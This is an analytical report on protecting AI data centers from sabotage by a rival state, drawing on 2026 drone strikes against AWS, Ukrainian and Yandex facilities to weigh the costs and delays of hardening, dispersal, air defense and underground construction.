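# Protecting AI computing clusters from sabotage by a leading rival: hardening, dispersal and concealment

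## What is at risk in an AI data center and how a rival might attack it

AI data centers house the specialized chips that companies and governments use to train and run AI models. The largest cost billions of dollars and draw as much electricity as a city. Inside, a fast network joins thousands of chips into a cluster that can work on a single job. The processing capacity of these clusters, called compute, is one of the main advantages that the leading countries in AI have over the rest.

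A country that is behind in AI (a trailing power) may fear that the leader will attack its clusters to stay ahead. Much of the writing on such attacks treats them as a threat states could use to deter each other from racing to more powerful AI. The trailing power has the more practical problem of keeping its program going if somebody carries out the threat. It can make sites better able to survive an attack (hardening), spread compute over many places so that no single loss is decisive (dispersal), or hide where the compute is and what a known site does (concealment). All of this costs money and takes time, and some of it slows the research it protects.

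### From the grid connection to the chip

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, drew up a budget for an example 400-megawatt data center in *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*, using Microsoft's Fairwater 1 in Wisconsin as the benchmark. The budget gives a good idea of what one large site contains.

High-voltage lines carry power to a substation at the edge of an AI data center site. Large transformers, usually outdoors, step the voltage down to a level the buildings can use. Batteries in an uninterruptible power supply cover the first minutes of an outage, and generators take over if it lasts. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describe both kinds of backup as typical equipment. Some planned campuses would generate their own power. One proposed site in rural Utah would have a nine-gigawatt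 gas plant with a dedicated pipeline, so it would depend on that pipeline instead of the public grid.

ChinaTalk's example 400-megawatt data center uses roughly 40 megawatts for cooling, networking, lighting and other overhead, and 48 for ordinary processors and storage. The remaining 312 megawatts power the AI chips, enough for 2,154 racks of Nvidia's GB200 system at 145 kilowatts each, or about 155,000 chips. The true number would be lower because the calculation ignores floor space and other limits.

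Nearly all of this power turns into heat. An AI rack can draw more than 100 kilowatts, while a rack of ordinary processors draws 5 to 15, so a hall that loses its cooling has to shut down within minutes. Water use varies widely by design. Vogt and Kollars mention large data centers that consume up to 5 million gallons a day, while Fairwater 1 uses a closed loop and needs 2.8 million gallons a year. A site that evaporates water depends on the local supply every day, but a closed-loop site hardly does. Both depend on pumps and on the outdoor equipment that releases the heat.

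The network takes up little of the budget, but a training job cannot run without it, because the chips must constantly exchange results. ChinaTalk also priced the same site with older Nvidia H200 chips, in about 29,500 servers. The roughly 11,000 switches and 236,000 cables in that version make up about 4% of the hardware cost. Storage systems hold the training data, the code and the saved models, and fiber lines connect the site to the outside world.

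Chips are the largest expense. ChinaTalk estimates that an American operator would spend about $4 billion on construction and $5.6 billion on Nvidia racks. A Chinese operator would spend $2.4 billion on construction and $4.2 billion on 520 of Huawei's CloudMatrix systems, which use so much more power that the site would have about half as much usable compute as the American one. These figures are rough, and ChinaTalk warns that hardware prices vary widely and that companies do not publish them. Even so, a bomb that wrecked the data halls would probably cost the operator far more than one that wrecked the substation, though the difference in lost time may be smaller.

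### Training, experiments and serving users

Developers use compute to train models, run experiments and serve users. Training produces a model by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers until the model performs well. Experiments are the many smaller runs researchers use to test ideas before committing to a large one. Serving users, or inference, means running a finished model to answer requests.

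The split between these uses matters for a country under attack, and the best figures are for OpenAI, an American company. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing capacity, OpenAI had a fleet of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates this at 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training, and the other half went to inference. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs.

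If Chinese developers divide their compute in a similar way (this is a guess), a government willing to cut off ordinary users could lose a large share of its chips and still move enough of the others to research to keep that work near its previous level. Large training runs would be harder to relocate because they can occupy more than 100,000 chips at once, and Vogt and Kollars expect that a single run could soon need a gigawatt. Experiments and inference fit more easily into the remaining clusters.

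A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, given enough chips. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive. A checkpoint is a saved state of an unfinished training run. It contains the weights so far and the additional data that the training software needs to continue, so it is usually several times larger, but it is still a set of files that can be copied. Destroying a cluster therefore destroys a model only if no copy exists elsewhere. An interrupted run has to resume from the last surviving checkpoint, and it needs a working cluster to do so.

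### The kinds of sabotage

Sabotage here means any deliberate act to stop or slow an AI program. Vogt and Kollars argue that data centers are attractive targets because they are large, fixed and expensive, and because an attacker can attack the local power, water and data lines instead of the building.

Cyberattacks threaten whatever software controls, including the power and cooling equipment, the training code, the data and the stored weights. The damage can look like an ordinary fault, and a secretly corrupted training run may waste months before anyone notices. A leading rival may also have better AI to help with the hacking. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared the hacking skill of a leading Chinese model with that of others, using a benchmark of turning known software flaws into working attacks.

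Insiders can reach almost anything, including offline backups. Fairwater 1 will employ about 500 people full time, which ChinaTalk considers high; other sites employ between a few dozen and a hundred. These figures don't include the researchers who have access to code and weights.

A country that imports its equipment is especially vulnerable to tampering, because an adversary could alter chips, control systems or their firmware before delivery. China is exposed to this risk because American companies design many of its best chips. Smugglers bring in a large number of these, and nobody can vouch for how they were handled on the way.

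Drones mostly carry small warheads, so they threaten the exposed equipment around the halls more than the chips inside. Destroying transformers or cooling units can shut down a site while leaving its core intact, which military planners call functional defeat. Missiles and heavy bombs can destroy the halls and the chips, but few states could deliver enough of these weapons against a well-defended country, and doing so would start a war.

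Vogt and Kollars think that data centers inside the United States or China have some protection from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks. A leading rival would therefore probably try covert methods before firing missiles at a nuclear power. If a trailing power spent its whole protection budget on concrete and burial, it would have no defense against these likelier attacks, which include dishonest employees and corrupted software updates.

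### The trailing power today

China is the trailing power to which all this applies most directly. How far it trails in compute depends on whether smuggled chips are counted. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which leaves them out, estimates that Chinese companies had just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, against more than 70% for five American companies. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of all the compute China had. Including smuggled chips would bring China's total to about 2 million H100-equivalents out of some 20 million worldwide, or close to 10%.

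ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a higher figure, 2.7 to 2.8 million, based on two separate methods, counting chips and estimating workloads. The chip count includes Western cloud capacity that Chinese companies can use. An attack on Chinese soil could not reach chips rented abroad, but the leading rival would not need to attack them because it could order the cloud companies to end the contracts.

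The low estimates of China's compute may understate it. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, nearly as much as OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025. Recent comparisons still show a wide American lead in compute. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) put it at about 9 to 1 in October 2026, and Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put it at roughly 7 to 1 in November.

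China is much shorter of chips than of buildings and power. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of Chinese data centers of all kinds, in over 1,000 facilities, against 56 gigawatts in the United States. But China cannot make chips quickly. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Losing the chips in a data hall would therefore hurt China much more than losing the hall itself.

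*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports Epoch AI's count of more than 60 giant sites finished or under construction in July 2026, only three of them in China. All the sites together account for about 27% of the world's AI compute. A good deal of compute is evidently already outside the giant sites, in China as elsewhere, though these figures don't show how much of it could handle a large training run.

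China is much closer in model quality. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models whose weights anyone can download with the best closed ones on sale. On December 3, 2026, the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that an American model had reached 93 days earlier. The comparison covers only publicly available models, and companies may have had stronger ones in private. Wang estimates a longer American lead of six to nine months. China therefore seems to be three to nine months behind on models, with perhaps a seventh to a ninth of the compute.

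Other countries face enemies that are closer than the leader in AI is. Iran struck Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in 2026, as part of a regional war, and Russia's data centers are within range of Ukrainian drones. The Emirates get their AI chips from the United States and have little reason to expect an American attack. These countries' experience is useful evidence about what happens to a data center under fire, but a defense against Iran or Ukraine may not work against a superpower.

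### Three questions for every measure

Judging a protective measure requires knowing how much compute would survive an attack, how soon the country could replace the rest, and how much slower research would run in the meantime. Together these determine the delay, meaning how much later the program reaches a given capability. Defenses that make a cluster harder to use also cause delay, because they slow research every day even if no attack comes.

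Research speed does not fall in proportion to compute. Parrack suggests that a leading American lab with about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart might do research about 1.9 times as fast, because research divides imperfectly among more machines. In that estimate, speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. If the same relation holds for losses, a program that lost half its compute would keep about 70% of its speed, and one that lost three quarters would keep about half. This extrapolates from one rough estimate, and it would not hold for a training run that needs a single large cluster and no longer has one.

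If we still take it at face value, a country that lost half its compute and needed a year to replace it would fall about three and a half months behind. A precaution that slowed research by 10% would cause the same delay over three years of peace. Either delay would roughly double the 93-day gap that Raschka measured.

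## What happened to data centers attacked in 2026

Iran, Russia and Ukraine all attacked data centers in 2026, and the owners' disclosures give a rough picture of what broke and how long recovery takes. Most of the sites were ordinary cloud facilities, which store data and run websites and apps for other companies, so the evidence is better on buildings, power and backups than on AI training.

### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

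On March 1, 2026, shortly after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers. AWS first said only that "objects" had caused sparks and a fire at one site in the United Arab Emirates, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. A day later, it confirmed that drones had hit two sites in the Emirates directly and that another had landed near a third site, in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026).

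The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply, and in some cases the water used to fight the fires did further damage. AWS did not break the losses down by cause. The water damage still matters for hardening, because strong walls do little good if a fire starts anyway and the sprinklers soak the servers.

Cloud companies guard against accidents by dividing each region into availability zones, which are separate data centers that can take over from one another. The Emirati region had three. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that standard recovery plans cover a local fire or power failure, and were inadequate when two zones were lost at once. Storage, databases and basic computing suffered outages. 404 Media reported that AWS told customers to restore their systems from backups in other regions, "ideally in Europe".

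The March strike in Bahrain impaired one zone. A second zone failed in April, and the whole region went offline. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) describes two notices that AWS posted on September 15, more than six months after the first strikes. AWS could not restore data stored only in Bahrain or only in one particular Emirati zone. It was still working on the other two Emirati zones. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups if they had them. AWS promised updates on the Emirates within months and on Bahrain in early 2027.

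Amazon is rich enough to buy almost any equipment it wants, yet neither region was fully working again after half a year. The company may not have hurried to install new servers within range of Iranian drones. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centers would be targets if the fighting resumed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. A government rebuilding its own AI program would probably try harder than Amazon did, but it would also have to worry about a second attack on the same site.

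### Kyiv in September

Russia stepped up its strikes on Ukrainian data centers and telecommunications in mid-September. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026) reported that the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thought Russia was looking for other ways to win after battlefield setbacks. Nelon's *Russian Strikes Hit Ukrainian Data Centers, Disrupting Internet for About 100,000 Households* (2026) reported that drone strikes on September 23 disrupted the internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. Russia's Defense Ministry said the data centers were handling intelligence for the Ukrainian military.

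Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) describes two more strikes. On September 25, Russian forces damaged Datagroup's data center in a Kyiv office building, but the company said backup sites kept all its services running. The next day, Russian forces hit Cosmonova's data center in another office building. The data center had to shut down, and several television channels lost their broadcasts. Both sites were small and the companies provide different services, but having working equipment elsewhere clearly helped Datagroup.

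Ukraine had also stored critical data on servers in allied European countries, and more companies moved data abroad after the September strikes. China could keep copies of its data in friendly countries too, but any AI work it moved abroad would be exposed to American pressure on cloud companies.

### Three strikes on Yandex

Ukraine retaliated in October, mainly against Yandex, which runs Russia's leading search engine, taxi, payment and delivery services, and a large cloud business. Drones struck three of the company's six data centers: Sasovo on October 8, Kaluga on October 9 and one of its two sites in the Vladimir region on October 11.

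Russians couldn't order taxis, make payments or check their email. Banks and retailers that kept their data with Yandex also had outages. Some arbitration courts reportedly postponed hearings, according to the Associated Press' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026).

Yandex had prepared for the loss of a data center by regularly shutting one down as a drill and moving its load to the other five, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*. But the October strikes completely shut down the Sasovo and Vladimir data centers and damaged the one in Kaluga. After the third strike, Yandex switched its cloud business to emergency mode and advised customers to arrange backup capacity with its competitors. A telecommunications analyst took this to mean Yandex had run out of spare capacity.

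AWS and Yandex both made the mistake of planning only for accidents, which seldom disable several separate data centers in the same week. An attacker can deliberately hit several, and each loss does more harm once the spare capacity is gone. A country that spreads its compute over six sites should therefore check what it could still run after losing three.

Yandex restored some services quickly, but replacing its damaged equipment will take longer. It was already bringing back its search engine, maps, taxis and mail on October 11, according to Xinhua's *Russian IT giant Yandex resuming services following Ukrainian drone attacks* (2026), and it restored most key cloud services over the following days by using other data centers. An industry source told the newspaper Kommersant that replacements could take up to six months to arrive, according to The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex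 data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026). Mikhail Klimarev, a Russian internet activist, doubted that even a year would be enough, given sanctions and a worldwide shortage of advanced chips.

By November 10, Yandex had restored 97.16% of its cloud customers' data and said the rest was unrecoverable because equipment was severely damaged and those customers had no backups on its platform. The loss could amount to roughly 100,000 terabytes, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). Customers who had used the company's backup tools lost nothing. By December 2, Yandex had restored access to 99.99% of the files in its storage service for individuals, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026). An AI developer should find it much easier to back up its models, which take up far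 less space than a cloud provider's customer data.

On October 14, Ukraine also struck a data center in Balakovo belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. On October 18, it struck one in St. Petersburg that served the social network VKontakte. The Balakovo site, which the Associated Press describes as an AI hub, was still under construction. Hitting an unfinished site can delay new computing capacity, though it interrupts no services. Neither company has said much about the damage.

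### The fate of Yandex's supercomputers

Yandex trains its language models on three supercomputers. Two, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, were in Sasovo, and the third, Galushkin, was in the Vladimir data center that Ukraine hit. All three use Nvidia's A100 chips, which American export controls make hard for Russia to replace.

Satellite images indicated serious damage to the data centers. Klimarev thought that probably nothing inside had survived, because the equipment is fragile and soot harms electronics. The Council on Foreign Relations predicted a further setback for Russian AI because the chips would be hard to replace.

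On October 26, Yandex announced that none of the supercomputers had been damaged. It had removed all three and was setting them up at new sites, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). Yandex is the only source for this, and it had good reason to reassure investors, since three days later it withdrew its revenue forecast for the year. The account is still plausible, because small warheads can wreck part of a building, or its power and cooling, without reaching every hall. The warheads must have destroyed some equipment indoors, though, since Yandex lost customers' data.

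If Yandex is right, it lost some training time but no AI chips to the strikes. The supercomputers were still not running at their new sites on October 26, at least two weeks after the old sites shut down. It is unclear how much longer the work took.

Russia's digital minister said that Yandex had moved its key systems to reserve sites it had prepared in advance, and that his ministry had helped it find more, according to ServerNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» не пострадали от атак беспилотников и заработают на других площадках* (2026). China is shorter on chips than on buildings, so it might be able to do the same.

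A modern AI cluster would be much harder to move than Yandex's three supercomputers, which date from 2020 and 2021. Chervonenkis fell from 19th in the world in 2021 to 101st by June 2026, and the other two ranked lower still. The three also worked independently, so Yandex could put them in different places. A cluster of 100,000 newer chips needs a lot of power and cooling in one place, and splitting it up would mean changing how the training works.

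### How an attack on an AI program would differ

Nobody has yet bombed a data center while it was training one of the world's best models. Yandex is the closest case, because two of the data centers it lost served both cloud customers and AI. But one Russian university estimates that Russia is three to five years behind the United States and China in AI, and the Council on Foreign Relations expects the strikes to have almost no effect on the global AI race.

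Yandex's quick recovery could also make a trailing power overconfident. A cloud company can restart its email service on its remaining servers, even in another city, and users will hardly notice. But if the only cluster big enough for a training run is out of action, a thousand spare servers scattered around the country may not help. Cloud customers, however, lost data partly because many of them had never made backups, and a government that expected an attack should have them.

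The attackers also differed from a leading rival. Ukraine sent drones against a country it was already fighting, and Iran, at war with the United States and Israel, sent them against neighbors that hosted American forces. The United States could hit Chinese data centers with much heavier weapons, and it has better intelligence on where its targets are. These cases therefore probably understate how much damage a determined leading rival could do. They provide almost no evidence about whether such a rival would attack a nuclear power at all, and they don't cover covert sabotage.

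Air defenses are also hard to judge from these cases. News reports focus on the drones that got through, and we can't work out a success rate without knowing how many others were shot down. It isn't clear why the defenses near Yandex's sites failed. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told the Associated Press that Russia doesn't have enough air defense to cover such a big country. China would have a similar problem if it tried to protect more than 1,000 data centers.

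### The Emirates reconsider a giant campus

The Emirates had planned to put 5 gigawatts of AI data centers on a single 10-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi, one of the largest such projects outside the United States. Officials began to review the plan soon after Iran started firing at its neighbors. In an April video, Iran's military singled out the campus's first phase, Stargate UAE, as a potential target.

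The UAE's AI data center project will now probably become a network of data centers across the country, Reuters sources said in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Officials are considering building some of them underground and putting those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The redesign also includes drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment, and will likely include blast-resistant concrete and extra power and cooling systems.

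Most of this has not been built yet. The part under construction is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that will cost $30 billion. Work on it began in 2025, and the first 200 megawatts were due to start operating by the end of 2026. The builders are expected to continue at the original site, with some added protection against air attack. The Emirates could still put the other 4 gigawatts elsewhere. Reuters could not find out how close officials were to a final plan, or how the changes would affect the cost and schedule. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said that work was going as planned and that it kept the details under continuous review. In mid-October, the Council on Foreign Relations still described the project as under review.

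Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that reinforced buildings, underground halls, jamming and air defenses are expensive and, even together, may not reliably stop a long campaign by swarms of cheap drones. They may not protect the outside power supply either. Spreading out the sites would at least keep a single attack from stopping the whole project, as long as they did not all depend on the same few power stations.

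### Russian plans and first steps

Besides moving its supercomputers, Yandex has opened new cloud zones at undisclosed locations and turned on backups by default, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. Default backups are cheap compared with a new building, and they address the problem that caused its customers to lose data.

The telecom operator Rostelecom began talking about "doomsday" data centers in mid-October, and by early November it was considering building them underground, probably with the mining company Nornickel. ServerNews' *«Ростелеком» намерен строить дата-центры под землёй для защиты от БПЛА* (2026) describes a plan with three successive levels of protection: a reserve data center that holds copies of the data, services spread over distant sites, and finally underground halls, which one consultant expects to cost 30 to 40% more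 than halls on the surface. Nornickel would contribute its mining capacity and infrastructure in regions with a suitable climate.

Russia already has at least one underground data center, owned by a cloud provider, in a former Soviet military bunker near Moscow. Thick metal doors divide it into sealed compartments. Reusing an old bunker is a much smaller job than digging a new hall for a large AI cluster. Officials from the digital and defense ministries have also discussed how to protect the country's data centers. *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed* (Cawley, 2026) reported in November that camouflage was among the ideas.

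## Reinforcing data centers and building them underground

Data center operators have traditionally spent little on physical protection. Dunton (2025), writing for the Security Industry Association, an American trade group, puts it at 5% or less of the construction budget at many data centers, and sometimes below 1% when the biggest companies build at scale. For ChinaTalk's example 400-megawatt site, which costs about $4 billion to build, 5% would be $200 million and 1% would be $40 million. That would cover fire walls, nets and some concrete, but not a cavern in rock. A cavern would also take time to build, and the delay could hurt a country trailing in AI more than the expense.

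### Fire walls and separate halls

Much of the damage from a small warhead comes from the fire it starts, and fire alone can destroy a data center. AFCOM, an association of data center professionals, cites the French company OVH, which lost an entire building in Strasbourg to a fire in March 2021.

A fire compartment is a section of a building whose walls, floors and doors can hold back a fire for a set time, usually an hour or more. If each data hall is its own compartment, with its own power and cooling, a drone that sets fire to one should leave the others running. But compartments don't keep weapons out, and a heavy bomb would break the walls between them. Separate buildings a few hundred meters apart give better protection, because an attacker needs at least one bomb for each.

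Satellite images indicated that the wing containing Yandex's data center in Sasovo had burned down completely, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drones are hitting Russia's biggest data centers* (2026). Yandex says both supercomputers there escaped damage. If both accounts are right, the supercomputers must have stood somewhere the fire didn't reach, perhaps by luck.

Separating the halls costs little at a new site with plenty of land. Optical cables can cover the extra distance with only a tiny delay. A training run that used every hall would still stop if one burned, but the operator could restart it from the last checkpoint on the remaining chips.

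### Nets and screens

Russian companies were using nets and cables against drones long before Ukraine attacked their data centers. *In Russia, Private Companies Have Been Left to Pick Up the Tab* (Prokopenko, 2026) describes an oil refinery where metal cables over a distillation column stopped a drone in April 2024. Another oil company hung nets over its processing units. Russian companies spent about 100 billion rubles (a little over $1 billion) on drone defenses of all kinds in 2024, and probably twice as much in 2025.

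A net catches a drone or sets off its warhead a few meters short of the building, but missiles and bombs go straight through. A net may be enough against a light drone. A large one can still damage the building from that distance, and it may tear a hole in the net for the next drone.

Data center operators in Russia began installing nets after the October strikes, according to The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026). The digital ministry's new guidelines recommend bunkers only for strategic sites still under construction, and additional layers of defense for existing ones. The Insider reports that these measures could raise operators' prices by as much as 10%. Customers would probably accept the increase more easily than another month of outages.

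### Concrete

The best evidence on concrete comes from Ukraine's power grid, which Russia has spent years attacking with missiles and Shaheds, large attack drones of Iranian design. In Ukrainian News' *Ukrenergo names 3 levels of protection of energy facilities from air strikes*, Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, then head of the grid operator Ukrenergo, described the three levels. The first uses sandbags and gabions (wire cages full of stones) to stop fragments and the blast from a near miss. The second is a concrete structure that can take a direct hit from a Shahed. The third is a much larger concrete structure meant to survive a direct hit by a single missile.

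Some of the barriers protecting Ukraine's energy facilities are 20 meters high and 2 meters thick. The early measures alone cut debris damage to substations by nearly 60%, according to NV's *How Ukraine fortifies its energy facilities from Russian missile and drone strikes*. Ukrinform's *Second-level protection has proven its effectiveness at energy facilities* quotes energy minister Denys Shmyhal as saying that second-level shelters had withstood up to 20 drone hits in some cases, as well as missile strikes. These figures come from the officials in charge of the program, who have reason not to publicize its failures. UNN's *Russia strikes the same targets with "Shaheds" up to 20 times* reports that Russia has doubled the power of its drones' warheads and kept returning to the same substations, so shelters that can stop current drones may be too weak for later ones.

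Shmyhal said in remarks reported by RBC-Ukraine that a second-level shelter costs less than $3 million, about as much as one interceptor missile for the American Patriot system. Defenders may need two or three interceptors for each incoming ballistic missile. The comparison somewhat overstates the shelters' value, because engineers designed them to withstand drones, and a direct hit by a ballistic missile is much harder to withstand. Still, unlike an interceptor, a shelter that survives one attack can protect against the next.

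Data halls are far bigger than transformers. Microsoft's Fairwater 1 has about 110,000 square meters (1.2 million square feet) of floor. Covering that area with a 2-meter-thick slab would take about 220,000 cubic meters of concrete. At an assumed $500 per cubic meter, the slab would cost about $110 million, less than 3% of the $4 billion construction budget.

The full cost would be higher because 2 meters of concrete weighs about 5 tonnes per square meter, many times what an ordinary roof can carry. The building would need much stronger columns and foundations, so its designers would have to plan for the slab from the start. At a finished site, engineers could build a separate frame over the hall or protect only the equipment outside it.

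ComNews' *Хоть под землю провались* (2026) compares the largest data center in Belarus, which opened in 2016, to a bunker. Its walls are 40 centimeters thick, and its concrete roof slabs are at least as thick. The comparison overstates the strength of the walls, which are made of aerated concrete, a light material full of air bubbles that insulates well but is much weaker than ordinary concrete. The reinforced roof would probably hold up better against a drone, but neither the roof nor the walls would stop a heavy bomb built to punch through concrete before it explodes.

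### Jamming and interceptors

Jammers drown out the radio signals that many drones need for steering or navigation. They can act on several drones at once and need no ammunition. But in *Сетки против дронов* (ComNews, 2026), an engineer at a Russian counter-drone firm says that ordinary jamming has no effect on drones controlled through an optical fiber. It also fails against winged drones that navigate with internal sensors and use AI to find the target at the end of the flight, so defenders have to destroy both kinds physically.

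Jamming can also interfere with equipment inside the data center. The head of a company that installs such systems told ComNews that its engineers solve this with the customer's specialists. The company combines detection, jamming and nets, so the nets can catch whatever the jammers miss.

Guns, interceptor drones and missiles can destroy threats that jamming cannot stop, but no single system works against all of them. *Fighting for the Light*, a paper from the British defense research institute RUSI, recommends that Ukraine use Patriot batteries against ballistic missiles and shorter-ranged systems against Shahed drones. A data center with only the cheaper, shorter-ranged systems could not stop a ballistic missile.

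In videos of the drone attack on Yandex, Meduza saw small-arms fire aimed at the drones, which it thinks came from mobile teams or automatic turrets. The drones still got through. Meduza concludes that defenses at a single site can't repel a massed attack, and that Russia has the resources for a layered defense only around Moscow. In June, Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that Russia was moving much of its air defense to a few prime targets, according to PBS News' *Zelenskyy says Russia is shifting air defenses to protect Moscow* (2026).

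Because of this shortage, a country could surround three giant campuses with good air defenses, but not several hundred smaller sites. If it spreads its compute out, most sites will have to rely on walls, nets and the attacker's limited supply of weapons. In either case, concrete and air defense work better together than alone. The IEA, an intergovernmental energy agency, credits the combination with repelling some recent attacks on Ukraine's grid.

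Private operators can do little of this on their own. The Uptime Institute's *Drones over data centers* (2026) notes that aviation law severely limits how they may respond to drones, and the Russian companies in Prokopenko's account have no access to military air defenses. In August, the San Francisco startup Impact Drones announced a project to protect data centers and other civilian sites with autonomous interceptor drones, according to ServerNews' *Impact Drones готовит автономные дроны-перехватчики для защиты ЦОД* (2026). A government that feared an attack could change the law or station its own troops at the site. It would need to act in advance, because crews take time to train.

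### Shallow burial

Builders can put a concrete hall in an open pit and cover it with several meters of earth, or build the hall at ground level and heap earth over it. The earth absorbs blast and fragments, and the concrete should survive most drones and many ordinary missiles. A large penetrating bomb could still reach the hall.

Small earth-covered shelters can go up quickly. After Ukraine attacked Russian bombers with drones in June 2025, satellite images showed ten reinforced bunkers covered with earth at one airbase. At another, Russia built two new concrete shelters within days, according to The Moscow Times (2025). But an aircraft shelter is an empty shell, while most of the work of building a data center goes into its power, cooling and network equipment.

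Ukrenergo's underground substations are a closer comparison. The company finished moving its first substation underground in 2026 and had started on a second, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine starts burying power substations ahead of a fourth winter of strikes*. Each costs tens of millions of dollars, at least several times the price of a concrete shelter for one transformer, though a substation contains much more equipment.

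The only figure for data centers is the Russian consultant's estimate, reported by ServerNews, that building underground costs 30 to 40% more because of digging, waterproofing and ventilation. That would add $1.2 to $1.6 billion to the $4 billion example. This is a long extrapolation, because the Yandex data center in Vladimir had a capacity of only about 20 megawatts, and a pit for a site 20 times as large would present different problems.

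### Existing underground data centers

Underground data centers are mostly small, and most occupy spaces dug for another purpose. *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026) describes Pionen, a 1943 civil defense bunker about 30 meters below Stockholm. The Swedish internet provider Bahnhof turned it into a data center with diesel engines that supply about 1.5 megawatts of backup power, enough for ten of Nvidia's GB200 racks if nothing else needed electricity.

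Iron Mountain, an American records company, runs a data center and a large archive in a former limestone mine in Boyers, Pennsylvania. The mine stays at 12 to 13 degrees Celsius all year, and only one road leads in. Swiss Fort Knox, in two former army bunkers in the Alps, mainly stores backups. Chapman's *Why a Mine in the Italian Alps is Home* reports that Trentino DataMine is building 5 megawatts of data center capacity in a working mine in northern Italy, enough to power about 34 of the same racks.

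The Lefdal data center in Norway, in a former olivine mine beside a fjord, is much larger. Its operator advertises room for about 200 megawatts and cools the servers with cold seawater. The Chinese internet company Tencent dug tunnels into a hill in Guizhou province for a site with a planned 300,000 servers. At an assumed 400 watts each, the servers would draw about 120 megawatts, though some may be outside the tunnels.

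Today's largest AI campuses are much larger than Lefdal. Vogt and Kollars, in their Modern War Institute article, mention an 840-megawatt Google campus under construction in Norway, more than four times Lefdal's full capacity, and plans for an 11-gigawatt site in Texas. A trailing power could fit valuable data and a modest cluster into an old mine or bunker, but it would probably have to excavate new space for a frontier training cluster.

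According to TechTarget's *Benefits and challenges of underground data centers*, converting an old mine or bunker can be much cheaper and faster than building a new data center on the surface, because the shell already exists. The premium the Russian consultant cited applies to builders who have to make the shell themselves.

### Digging a cavern for one gigawatt

A one-gigawatt site with Fairwater's ratio of floor area to power would need about 280,000 square meters (3 million square feet) of floor. *Inside a multibillion dollar AI data center* (Goldman and Rapp, 2026) puts a typical data center from before the AI boom at 100,000 to 300,000 square feet, so the site would be 10 to 30 times as large. Fitting it underground in single-floor caverns 20 meters wide would take about 14 kilometers of cavern.

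If the caverns are 10 meters high, the halls take up 2.8 million cubic meters. Adding 50% for access tunnels, pipes, electrical rooms and fuel brings the total to 4.2 million cubic meters, or about 11 million tonnes of rock. Building two floors in taller caverns would shorten the halls but wouldn't reduce the volume much.

The price of excavation depends on the rock, local wages and how much steel and sprayed concrete it takes to hold up the roof. At an assumed $100 to $500 per cubic meter, the digging would cost between $420 million and $2.1 billion. The consultant's premium of 30 to 40% gives a higher figure because it also covers waterproofing and ventilation. Scaled up, ChinaTalk's construction costs come to about $10 billion per gigawatt in the United States and $6 billion in China, so the premium would be $3 to $4 billion in the United States and $1.8 to $2.4 billion in China.

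The chips cost far more than the digging. ChinaTalk's figures imply about $14 billion per gigawatt for Nvidia racks and $10.5 billion for Huawei's. Even at $500 per cubic meter, the digging would cost only 15% as much as the Nvidia racks. ServerNews reports that a buried data center should last 15 to 20 years. Operators often plan to replace AI chips after about five, so one cavern could house three or four sets, and the digging cost per set would be modest.

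Time is the bigger problem. If ten crews each removed 500 cubic meters a day, the excavation would take 28 months; twenty crews would need 14. The crews must first dig access tunnels to reach the halls, and bad rock could delay the work, but electricians could start on finished halls while digging continued elsewhere. Going underground would perhaps add one to two and a half years.

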